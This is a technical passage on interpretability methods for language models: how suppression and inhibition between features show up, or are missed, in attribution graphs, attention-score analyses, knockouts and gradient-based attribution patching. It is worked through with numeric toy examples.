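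The factor used to scale a feature's activation matters particularly for suppression. Ameisen and colleagues often reverse the activation instead of setting it to zero, because zero tends to change the output too little. Reversing an inhibitor makes it promote its target. If a target's other inputs add up to −2 and the inhibitor adds −4, setting the inhibitor to zero raises the total from −6 to −2, while reversing it raises the total to +2.

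| Inhibitor's activation | Its edge | Input to the target | Target active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −4 | −6 | No |
| Set to zero | 0 | −2 | No |
| Reversed | +4 | +2 | Yes |

Reversing the sign of an inhibitory feature can activate a target that would have stayed silent even without that feature. Showing that one feature keeps another silent therefore requires setting the first feature to zero, or to its value on a contrasting prompt.

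Suppose the graph has *s* inhibiting *t*, and *t* promoting a token. Weakening *s* will raise *t* more or less automatically, but the token's probability may not rise, since other parts of the model may counteract the change or the link from *t* to the token may not exist in the model. Effects downstream of *t* are therefore a real test of the graph. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to effects on the model's output, so the random sport the model named for Michael Batkin is better evidence than any measured change in the "can't answer" features.

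Even the model's output after an intervention can mislead if attention stays frozen. Lindsey and colleagues studied a disguised request for bomb-making instructions, which Claude 3.5 Haiku started to answer before writing "However" and refusing. In the graph, one group of refusal features has negative edges to "However" and promotes a refusal that begins with "I". Features that mark a new sentence promote "However". Setting the new-sentence features to zero with attention frozen mostly stopped the model from writing "However", and it refused directly. When attention could change, the same intervention made the model keep complying.

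### Whether the transcoder computes the same way

All of these edges belong to the CLT, which could reproduce the model's outputs by a different method than the model uses. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this concern mechanistic faithfulness and compares it to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same result from the same list. Adding error nodes doesn't help, since they only make the activations match on the original prompt.

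To measure the difference, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the original 18-layer model and to the corrected one that underlies the graphs, then compared the effects. One layer later, the two changes in activation had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Agreement got much worse over further layers. The sizes of the changes diverged more than their directions, which the researchers suspect is due to the frozen normalisation divisors.

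A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Most features that respond strongly to the change will still respond with the right sign, but a feature whose input direction is nearly perpendicular to the change could receive positive input in one model and negative input in the other. Weak negative edges that span many layers are therefore the least reliable.

Training can also lead the CLT to use a different method from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small network that computes a Boolean function by a known multi-step procedure. The CLT can replace those steps with a sum of one-step circuits that matches the network's behaviour.

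The training penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use makes such shortcuts cheap. For each feature, it is proportional to

tanh(*c* · ‖W_dec‖ · *a*)

where *c* is a constant, *a* is the feature's activation and ‖W_dec‖ is the length of all its output vectors joined into one. Suppose the model computes B in one layer and uses it to compute E in the next, each write has length 1, and *c* and *a* are also 1. With one feature for each step, the penalty is 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. A single early feature that writes both B and E has a joint length of √2, so its penalty is tanh(1.41) = 0.89. If the reconstruction is equally good, training favours the single feature.

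If E then inhibits a later feature, the graph will have a negative edge from the early feature and no node for E. The edge has the right sign but the wrong source, so a researcher looking for the inhibitor in E's layer would not find it in the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a related case. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves Copenhagen's match to be filled in, transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT merged into features in the first layer. In the separate transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforced each other over several layers, and this interaction doesn't appear in the CLT graph. The CLT was designed partly to merge repeated copies of a feature, which makes a graph easier to read, but merging is an error when the layers were computing different things. Building the graph with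 both kinds of transcoder is a reasonable check, though a disagreement between them doesn't show which one matches the model.

### Evidence carriers and gates

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found inhibition between features by comparing runs of Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers, with and without an intervention. The researchers added a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to the residual stream at layer 37 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Across 500 concepts, the model answered yes in roughly 39% of trials at the injection strength used for most tests, and it never answered yes without an injection.

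To see what produces the default "No", the researchers used direct logit attribution to select the 200 transcoder features that most favoured "No" over "Yes". They call these features gates. Many are most active without an injection and become less active as the injected vector gets stronger, whether it points in the original direction or the opposite one.

Resetting the gates to their no-injection values during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Inserting the gates' values from injection runs into ordinary runs raised detection to at most 25.1%. The 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" had no meaningful effect in either test. So the model seems to report an injection mainly because the push towards "No" weakens.

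The study attributes this weakening to "evidence carriers", features in earlier layers that become more active as the injection gets stronger. Their output vectors point against the gates' input vectors. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, each with a small effect. Resetting 441,000 of them to their no-injection values reduced detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, but inserting their injected values into runs without an injection raised detection only to about 10.5%.

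A more direct test also supported the link between the two groups. Resetting all the carriers roughly doubled the activation of the top-ranked gate, in layer 45, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. Resetting features with only weak connections to the gate left its activation nearly unchanged. Results were similar for two other gates.

The researchers had selected carriers partly for their negative weights into the gates, so resetting the carriers removes a negative input and was bound to raise the gates' activation. The fall in detection is stronger evidence because it depends on the rest of the model. Resetting the carriers also raised the gate's activation for "Monuments", a concept the model never detected, so suppressing one gate is not enough to produce a report. Across concepts, the correlation between the gate's activation and detection was only −0.228.

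The same study builds attribution graphs from the effect of steering itself. For injection strength *s*, feature activation *A* and a target *L*, such as the logit difference between "Yes" and "No", the importance of a feature is

importance = (1 / Δ*L*) · ∫ (∂*L*/∂*A*) · (∂*A*/∂*s*) d*s*

where Δ*L* is the total change in the target and the integral runs from no injection to full strength. A feature scores highly if the injection changes it and it in turn changes the answer. Because the integral starts at zero strength, a gate that is silent at full strength still counts, provided it was active at the start. An ordinary attribution graph for the injected run would omit it.

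The signs have a different meaning here, because a feature that writes against "Yes" gets a positive score if losing it helps the answer. Suppose a gate has activation max(0, 3 − *s*), where *s* is the injection strength, and the logit difference is minus that activation. As *s* goes from 0 to 4, the difference rises from −3 to 0. The gate lowers the difference and the injection lowers the gate, so the product of the two derivatives is (−1) × (−1) = +1 until the gate closes at *s* = 3, and the gate's importance is 3/3 = +1.

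The same happens with edges, whose values include a third factor, the derivative of the later feature with respect to the earlier one. For a carrier that rises with the injection and inhibits this gate, the product is (−1) × (−1) × (+1) = +1, so an inhibitory link has a positive edge. The published diagrams scale edge width by magnitude and show the gate in layer 45 as a large node. Establishing that the carriers inhibit the gate requires measuring how its activation changes when theirs does, as the resetting experiment did.

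## Suppression through softmax attention

Freezing attention patterns hides suppression that occurs through the softmax. A head's attention weights add up to one, so raising the score of one earlier token reduces the weights on all the others, and lowering it increases them.

### Scores and weights

For a head at a given position, let *s*(*j*) be the score it gives to position *j* before the softmax. The attention weight is

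*A*(*j*) = exp(*s*(*j*)) / Σ*ₖ* exp(*s*(*k*))

and its derivatives are

∂*A*(*i*) / ∂*s*(*j*) = −*A*(*i*) · *A*(*j*), for *i* ≠ *j*

∂*A*(*i*) / ∂*s*(*i*) = *A*(*i*) · (1 − *A*(*i*))

Raising the score at *j* lowers the attention weight at *i* at a rate equal to the product of the two weights. Suppose a head attends only to two names, Mary and John, each with a score of 2, and a suppressor then lowers John's score to 0. The head adds 4 times each name's attention weight to that name's logit.

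| | Without the suppressor | With the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Score of Mary | 2 | 2 |
| Score of John | 2 | 0 |
| Attention to Mary | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Attention to John | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Logit of Mary minus logit of John | 0 | 3.05 |

The attention weight on Mary rises from 0.50 to 0.88 although no component acted on Mary directly. With attention frozen at the values in the last column, linear attribution credits the Mary token with +3.52 and the John token with −0.48. It assigns zero to the suppressor, although removing the suppressor would erase the whole difference.

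The derivative gives only a rough estimate for a change this large. At the starting weights it is −0.25, which predicts a rise of 0.5 in Mary's weight instead of the actual 0.38. The derivative shrinks along with John's weight and is close to zero once one position holds almost all the attention, which causes problems for gradient methods.

Attention weights depend only on differences between scores, so raising Mary's score from 2 to 4 would give the same weights as lowering John's to 0. With a third position, the two changes give different weights. Suppose the first token, where idle heads tend to attend, has a score of 4.

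| Attention to | Before | John's score lowered by 2 | Mary's score raised by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.107 | 0.117 | 0.468 |
| John | 0.107 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| First token | 0.787 | 0.867 | 0.468 |

The suppressor removes almost all of the attention weight on John, and softmax redistributes it to the other positions in proportion to the weight they already have. Here most of it goes to the first token, so Mary gains very little. How much one position gains when another loses weight therefore depends on every other position in the prompt.

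### Distractors in GPT-2 small

A component can also weaken a link by drawing attention to something else. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for this in GPT-2 small. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features, on the output of each attention head. Many of the features follow a simple pattern, such as activating on "then" when "If" came earlier.

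For each such pattern, the researchers looked for a distractor, a feature that attracts more attention than the usual key and contributes negatively to the output feature. One feature in the first layer responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address. If the token "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and the feature activates less strongly. Someone looking only at the texts that activate the feature most would see web addresses and could easily miss this exception.

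Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a pattern also contained its distractor, and their average activation was lower. To test whether distractors caused the drop, the researchers took examples that matched patterns in the first layer and added one to four copies of a distracting token at the start. The average activation fell further with each added copy. It is less clear how common distractors are, since the paper reports them for over a third of these features in its introduction and for a majority in its results section.

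In these tests, a distractor suppresses the feature in two ways. It takes attention away from "If", and by definition it also writes against the feature. Suppose "If" contributes 1 per unit of attention and the distractor contributes −0.2. Without the distractor, attention to "If" is 0.8 and the feature's input is 0.8. With it, "If" and the distractor each get 0.4, so the input is 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.32. Competition for attention accounts for 0.40 of the 0.48 drop, and the negative write accounts for 0.08. Separating the two effects in the model requires measuring the attention weights as well as the feature's activation.

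### Splitting a score into feature pairs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to explain where heads attend. Their method, QK attribution, relies on the score before the softmax being bilinear, which means that it is linear in the residual stream at the query position and also linear in the stream at the key position. If each stream is a sum of features, multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features. In the notation of *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which works out the same expansion, the score is

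*s* = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *z*(*i*) · *z*(*j*) · *w*(*i*, *j*) + bias terms

where *z*(*i*) is the activation of feature *i* at the query position, *z*(*j*) that of feature *j* at the key position, and *w*(*i*, *j*) a number fixed by the head's weights. Kamath and colleagues also include terms for the part of each stream that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Each term has a sign, so the suppressor from the first example becomes visible. Suppose the query position has two active features, one for "a name should come next" and one for "John occurs twice".

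| Query-side feature | Key-side feature | Contribution to Mary's score | Contribution to John's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name should come next | Is a name | +2 | +2 |
| John occurs twice | Is John | 0 | −2 |
| Total | | 2 | 0 |

The S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit would be expected to produce terms like the −2.

Kamath and colleagues tested their account by editing features only where selected heads compute their attention scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". QK attributions linked this to heads that attend to names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names. They had to edit roughly 3–10% of all heads, probably because later heads compensate for those that stop attending.

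### Which heads carry an edge

An edge in an attribution graph can pass through many heads, so a researcher first has to know which heads' scores to examine. Kamath and colleagues calculate a head loading, the share of an edge that each head carries. For head *h*, source feature *s* at position *p* and target feature *t* at position *q*, the loading is

loading(*h*) = *a*(*s*) · *a*(*t*) · (*v*(*t*) · O*ₕ*V*ₕ* *v*(*s*)) · *A*(*h*, *q*, *p*)

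Here *a* is a feature's activation, *v* its vector, O*ₕ*V*ₕ* the head's OV matrix, and *A*(*h*, *q*, *p*) the head's attention from *q* to *p*. The loadings of all heads sum to the part of the edge that passes through attention.

This calculation needs features at every layer, because features several layers apart are connected by too many chains of heads to separate. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the residual stream at each layer and connected only features in adjacent layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head in sequence. The drawback is that attributions through the MLP layers are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt under study.

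As in direct logit attribution, the attention weight affects only the size of a loading, not its sign. A negative loading means the head copies something that counts against the target feature. It doesn't show that anything reduced the head's attention. If the other factors multiply to 5 and the attention weight is 0.5, the loading is 2.5. If something suppresses the weight to 0.01, the loading falls to 0.05 and the head looks irrelevant. A researcher who examines only heads with high loadings will miss heads whose attention has been suppressed, much as an attribution graph omits silent features.

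### Concordance and discordance heads

Comparing two prompts can reveal such heads. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes". When they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No".

The researchers expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, a feature for plausible properties of things was active on the yellow prompt, and a feature for discordant statements was active on the red one. Both received strong input from the "banana" token, mostly from similar, generic features of nouns. The features at "banana" therefore did not explain why the model answered the two prompts differently.

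Different heads carried the edges on the two prompts. The researchers call those that carried them on the yellow prompt concordance heads and those that carried them on the red prompt discordance heads. QK attributions gave the following signs for the interaction between the colour on the query side and "banana" on the key side.

| Feature pair | Concordance heads' score | Discordance heads' score |
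|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Positive | Negative |
| Red and banana | Negative | Positive |

On the yellow prompt, the match between colour and fruit makes the concordance heads attend more to "banana" and the discordance heads attend less to it. This is upstream gating of the discordance heads. The two groups don't need to inhibit each other, since the same pair of features acts on both with opposite signs.

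The team tested this on the yellow prompt by adding a "red" feature and reducing a "yellow" feature in the queries of both groups. The concordance heads attended less from the colour to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" under a moderately strong intervention. In other tests, scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head flipped the answer, and scaling several heads together had a stronger effect.

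These tests show that the heads' queries and outputs can control the answer. They are weaker evidence of how much the negative terms matter in the unmodified model, because adding "red" and reducing "yellow" change positive and negative terms together. Setting only the yellow–banana term in the discordance heads to zero would isolate the suppression. If those heads then attended to "banana" on the yellow prompt, this would show that the negative term normally prevents them from doing so.

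Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so that all of them are needed for a "Yes", whereas one discordance head can signal that something is wrong. A bias towards "No" from some other source would produce the same asymmetry.

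The same heads distinguished "18+5=23?" from "18+6=23?". On the first prompt, features for numbers separated by an interval of 5 interacted with the feature for "5", raising the concordance heads' score and lowering the discordance heads' score. On the second, the signs reversed. The heads' weights fit this account, since the eigenvalues of their QK matrices are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. A positive eigenvalue means that a query raises the score of a key with matching content, and a negative one means that it lowers that score.

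### Explaining the competition

QK attributions explain attention scores one position at a time. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that these attributions don't directly explain the attention pattern, which "involves competition between the attention scores at multiple context positions". The negative terms are available for every position, but the researchers still have to find the important inhibitory effects by hand.

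The sign of a term's contribution to one position's score doesn't determine whether the term raises or lowers attention to that position. A query-side feature that adds 1 to Mary's score and 3 to John's reduces attention to Mary. A feature that adds 1 to every position's score has no effect on attention.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, address part of this gap. Their method, ACC++, looks for the causes of an attention weight after the softmax, and so takes all competing positions into account. It works in four steps:

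1. Choose a head and a pair of positions with a high attention weight.
2. Split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output along the singular vectors of the head's QK matrix. Each piece is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the weight, using integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input.
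4. Remove the candidates with the highest estimates one by one, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.

In the first example, the suppressor contributes 0 to Mary's score and −2 to John's. Removing it lowers Mary's weight from 0.88 to 0.50. With a threshold of 0.6, ACC++ could therefore list the suppressor as a cause of attention to Mary, even though it changes only John's score.

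An earlier version of the method used a linear approximation to attention. Accounting for the softmax and defining the signals more precisely shrank the average trace on IOI from 639 connections to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B.

The IOI traces also raise the question of whether the S-Inhibition Heads suppress a name directly. Franco and colleagues traced the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". L8H6, one of the S-Inhibition Heads, writes the same signal at "to", and the Name Mover Head L9H9 then attends to "Kelly" because the two match. Franco and colleagues describe this as L8H6 suppressing "Jack". But in this account, the signal raises the score of "Kelly", and "Jack" loses attention through the softmax.

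In representative circuits for the two name orders, the combined query-side signals to L9H9 pointed in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity was negative). The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the traces. A language model wrote and judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B passed a test that compared their strongest examples with random text.

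ACC++ starts from a high attention weight and removes signals until the weight falls, so it can find a suppressor only if the suppression raises that weight. It will not select a signal whose only effect is to lower the weight. For example, if suppression kept a head from attending to "banana", there would be no link to "banana" to trace.

### Rotary position embeddings

GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, so a feature can represent position like any other information. Many newer models, including Pythia and Gemma-2, instead use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its position. This makes the attention score depend on how far apart the two tokens are. Kamath and colleagues note that position therefore influences attention without being present in the residual stream, which QK attributions break down. They expect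 QK attributions to extend to such models.

The rotation can change the sign of an interaction. Suppose a query and a key are identical vectors of length 1 in a plane, and the rotation is 30 degrees per position. Their score is the cosine of the angle between them after rotation. At distance 0 it is 1, at distance 3 it is 0, and at distance 6 it is −1. So the same two features raise the attention score when the tokens are close together and lower it when they are six positions apart. Real heads add up many planes that rotate at different speeds, so the reversal will rarely be this clean. Even so, a suppressive feature pair in such a model should be reported with the distance at which it was measured.

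Franco and colleagues keep a single QK matrix per head by applying an equivalent rotation to the residual stream vectors before the matrix, which gives the same score as rotating the queries and keys. The method requires the query and key matrices to have full rank, and they checked that these matrices were numerically well behaved in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Using a single QK matrix makes analysis easier, but the score still depends on distance through the rotated vectors.

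### Attribution graphs that include attention

Recent work has also tried to make attention sparse enough to trace. In February 2026, OpenMOSS, which develops the *Llamascopium* library for training sparse models, introduced Complete Replacement Models. These replace the MLP layers with transcoders and the attention layers with low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which consists of many heads that are mostly inactive and each write in a single direction. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes an online tool for building circuit graphs on Qwen3-1.7B in which attention features are separate nodes. For each of these nodes, the tool lists the single features and the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its attention from one position to another.

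A list of contributors to an active link still doesn't explain why other links didn't form. The replacement may also reproduce the attention layers' outputs by a different method, a risk it shares with cross-layer transcoders. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model itself further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of an edge's attribution, compared with more than forty in the original model. Suppression found in the retrained model may not exist in the original.

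Much of the field still treats attention weights as constants. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this when it builds attribution graphs for the image generator FLUX.1. It leaves the question of why the model attends where it does to future work.

### Removing a link

Attention knockout tests whether attention between two positions affects a model's prediction, but it doesn't explain why the attention score has the value it does. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) sets the score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. It does this in every head over a window of consecutive layers and measures the change in the probability of the predicted answer.

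"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" (Geva et al., 2023) tested the effect of blocking attention from the last position on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". Blocking attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle to upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The experiments used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion).

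A search for suppression looks for links whose removal helps the answer. But knocking out a link also changes the other attention weights, because the softmax distributes the lost weight among the remaining positions, dividing each of their weights by 1 − *A*(*j*). Suppose a head gives Mary a weight of 0.6, John 0.3 and the first token 0.1. As before, the head adds 4 times its attention weight on each name to that name's logit, and it copies nothing from the first token.

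| | Intact | John's weight set to zero after the softmax | Link to John knocked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to Mary | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Attention to John | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention to the first token | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Logit difference | 1.20 | 2.40 | 3.43 |

Setting the attention weight on John to zero after the softmax raises the logit difference by 1.20, the amount the link to John was subtracting. The knockout raises it by 2.23 because it also increases attention to Mary. Knocking out the link to the first token would raise the difference from 1.20 to 1.33, so that link would appear to suppress Mary even though it copies nothing and only takes up attention. Comparing the two interventions separates the effect of what a link copies from the effect of the attention it takes up.

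Newer studies compare each knockout with others in the same layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) examines attention heads that link an identity to an associated item. It blocks that link and, as a control, the link to an identity without the association. A knockout changes the model's computation as well as the information available to it, so *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks ten kinds of link for comparison, either in windows of four layers or in all layers.

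A control is most useful if its blocked link has a similar attention weight to the tested link. Removing a link with a weight of 0.5 doubles the weight of every other position, while removing one with a weight of 0.05 raises the others by about 5%. If the control link has a much lower weight than the tested link, the tested link's larger effect may come from the redistributed attention.

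## Gradient estimates at saturated attention and closed gates

Activation patching needs a separate model run for each component it tests, which becomes impractical for single neurons in a large model. On a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches at once. Many of the estimates are good, but some miss a strong suppressor or give its effect the wrong sign.

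### Replacing a patch with a slope

Let *f*(*a*) be the metric as a function of one component's activation *a*, and let *a′* be that activation on the corrupted prompt. The component's effect is *f*(*a*) − *f*(*a′*). The gradient is the slope of *f* at *a*, and a straight line with that slope predicts

*f*(*a′*) ≈ *f*(*a*) + (*a′* − *a*) · ∂*f*/∂*a*

which rearranges to

effect ≈ (*a* − *a′*) · ∂*f*/∂*a*

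The estimate is exact if *f* is a straight line between the two activations.

A single backward pass, the same calculation used to train a network, gives the slope for every activation in the model. Attribution patching therefore needs only a forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimated that testing each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, while attribution patching takes about as much computation as four. Nanda recommends using the technique to find candidates, then checking them with real patches.

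Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to connections between components and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP ranks all connections by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the highest. This can keep strong suppressors but hides their sign, as in the pruning of attribution graphs.

Averaged over three tasks, EAP recovered published circuits better than ACDC, the search that deletes connections one at a time, but its estimates for individual connections were inaccurate. In a small model that completes Python docstrings, the squared correlation between estimated and exact effects was only 0.27, and the estimates were about twice as large as the exact ones. One outlier was a mildly suppressing connection. Corrupting it raised the logit difference slightly, and EAP overestimated the rise.

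The method also fails completely when the metric is KL divergence from the clean output and the gradient is taken on the clean run. The divergence is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero and every component gets an estimate of zero, as Syed and colleagues point out.

### Saturated attention

Suppose a head attends to only two positions, Mary and John, and Mary's attention score exceeds John's by 8. The weight on Mary is 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁸) = 0.9997, and its slope with respect to the score gap is 0.9997 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.00034. A patch that reverses the gap to −8 lowers the weight to 0.0003, a change of about −1. The gradient estimate of this change is 0.00034 × (−16) = −0.005, which is nearly 190 times too small.

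The gap might exist because a suppressor lowers John's score by 16. The suppressor's effect on Mary's weight is then +1, but its estimated effect is +0.005. The estimate has the right sign, but a researcher who ranks components by their estimates would discard the suppressor. Taking the gradient on the corrupted run doesn't help, because the slope at a gap of −8 is also 0.00034. The curve is steep only near a gap of 0, which neither prompt produces. The more completely a component suppresses attention to a position, the smaller its gradient becomes.

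Gradient estimates are too large when the patch itself causes saturation. If the gap starts at 0, the slope is 0.25, so a patch that raises the gap to 8 has an estimate of 0.25 × 8 = 2, while the real change is about 0.5. Nanda considers overestimates less harmful than near-zero estimates, because a real patch will reveal an overestimate, while a component with a near-zero estimate may never be patched.

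### Closed gates

A gate can cause an error of sign as well as size. Take a component A that adds to a signal and also closes the gate the signal passes through:

output = sigmoid(2 − 4A) × (1 + A)

With A = 1, the gate is 0.12 and the output is 0.24. Removing A raises both to 0.88. The effect of A on the output is therefore −0.64, so A suppresses it. Different gradient calculations give quite different estimates of this effect.

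| Calculation | Effect of A |
|---|---|
| Remove A and recompute | −0.64 |
| Hold the gate at 0.12 and count only what A adds to the signal | +0.12 |
| Gradient at A = 1 | −0.72 |
| Gradient at A = 0 | +0.46 |
| Average of five gradients between A = 0 and A = 1 | −0.65 |

Holding the gate fixed gives the wrong sign because it leaves out the route by which A suppresses, much as a frozen attention pattern does in an attribution graph. The ordinary gradient includes that route and has the right sign at A = 1. At A = 0, the gate is nearly open and closes slowly at first as A increases, so the gradient mostly reflects what A adds to the signal. Nanda's version of attribution patching takes its gradient on the corrupted run, so it would give A the sign of a promoter if the corrupted prompt switches A off.

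A stronger A closes the gate almost completely, which brings back the saturation problem. With A = 3, removing A raises the output by 0.88, but the gradient at A = 3 gives an effect of only −0.002.

In an ordinary MLP, the activation function acts as the gate. Suppose other components add 3 to a neuron's input and a suppressor adds −4, so the input is −1.

| Activation function | Output with the suppressor | Output without it | Exact effect | Gradient estimate |
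|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| GELU | −0.16 | 3.00 | −3.15 | +0.33 |

ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so the gradient estimate of the suppressor's effect is zero. GELU, the smooth version used in GPT-2 and Pythia, reaches its minimum at an input of about −0.75. Below that point its slope is negative (−0.08 at −1), so multiplying it by the suppressor's −4 gives a small positive number, and a strong suppressor looks like a weak promoter.

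Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use gated MLPs, which resemble the toy example more closely. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the same residual stream, passes one through an activation function and multiplies it by the other. A component can therefore change the signal and the gate together, as A does. These models compute the gate with GELU or the similar SiLU instead of a sigmoid, so it can also be slightly negative, which reverses the sign of the signal.

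### Recomputing attention in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching misses in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found two causes, saturated attention and cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Their method, AtP*, corrects for each separately.

To deal with saturation, it avoids drawing a straight line through the softmax. It combines the corrupted query with the clean keys, recomputes the attention weights exactly, and uses the gradient only for what happens after them:

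effect ≈ Σ*ⱼ* (*A*(*j*) − *A′*(*j*)) · ∂*f*/∂*A*(*j*)

Here *A* is the clean attention weight and *A′* is the recomputed one. In the example with a gap of 8, suppose each unit of attention to Mary adds 4 to the logit for Mary. The plain estimate of the suppressor's effect is then 4 × 0.005 = 0.02, and the corrected estimate is 4 × 1 = 4. The same correction works for keys, and correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes. On a Pythia-12B prompt about which country Barcelona is in, many of the missed components were queries and keys that changed attention strongly, and this correction accounted for most of the improvement.

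The estimate still uses the gradient to approximate the remaining nonlinearities, so it can again be far too small if the patched head feeds a second head whose attention is also saturated.

### Cancellation

Suppose a component adds 2.0 to the logit difference directly but also causes a later component to subtract 2.2, for a total effect of −0.2. If the gradient understates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −1.98, the estimated total is +0.02, which has the wrong sign and a tenth of the true magnitude.

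Suppression tends to produce such cancellation because a later component often opposes an earlier one by reading what the earlier one wrote. The earlier component then has a positive direct effect and a negative indirect effect. The copy-suppressing head L10H7 and the erasing heads in GELU-4L oppose earlier heads in this way.

AtP* addresses cancellation with a step called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that contains the opposing component gives an estimate of +2.0. In a 24-layer model, that one pass raises the component's average score from 0.02 to about 0.11, which may be enough to get it tested.

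For three neurons that GradDrop had recovered, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of the direct effect by the size of the total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. A ratio well above 1 means that other routes cancel most of the direct effect. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between indirect routes. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the prompt.

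Kramár and colleagues designed AtP* to estimate the magnitude of a component's effect, not its sign, and they define a component's contribution as an absolute value. The layer-by-layer estimates could still help a researcher look for suppression if they were saved before averaging. An estimate that jumps from +0.02 to +2.0 when one layer is blocked indicates that this layer counteracts the component.

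The AtP* paper also proposes a check for components the method has missed. The check patches random subsets of the low-ranked components and calculates an upper bound on the largest remaining effect. It assumes that the effects of separate patches roughly add up. Gating violates this assumption, so the bound is less reliable where suppression is strong.

### Averaging gradients along a path

The slope at a single point can mislead because the curve bends between the two prompts. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which, like ACC++, uses integrated gradients, averaging the slope over several points between the prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses five points. In the toy examples, five evenly spaced points are enough, giving −1.05 for the change in the saturated attention weight (the exact value is −1.00) and −0.65 for the gate.

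EAP-IG moves the input embeddings gradually from one prompt to the other, so every component changes at the same time. Halfway along, a suppressor and the components it acts on are all in intermediate states, and the average slope mixes their influences. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) contrasts this with moving one head's activation while everything else stays at its clean value, which converges to the exact effect of patching that head. With ten steps on Llama-3.1-8B, the single-head method takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task.

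*Have Faith in Faithfulness* tested EAP-IG by the faithfulness of its circuits, meaning how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. On many tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's, though exact patching sometimes did better than both. These results don't show whether the scores have the right sign, because a faithful circuit can include a connection whose score has the wrong sign if the score's magnitude is large enough.

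Later steps often remove a score's sign. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes computing component scores by summing the absolute scores of a component's connections. It also notes that KL divergence suits EAP-IG because researchers usually judge circuits by it. Averaging gradients along the path avoids the zero gradient at the clean point, but doesn't restore the sign that KL divergence discards.

### Relevance patching

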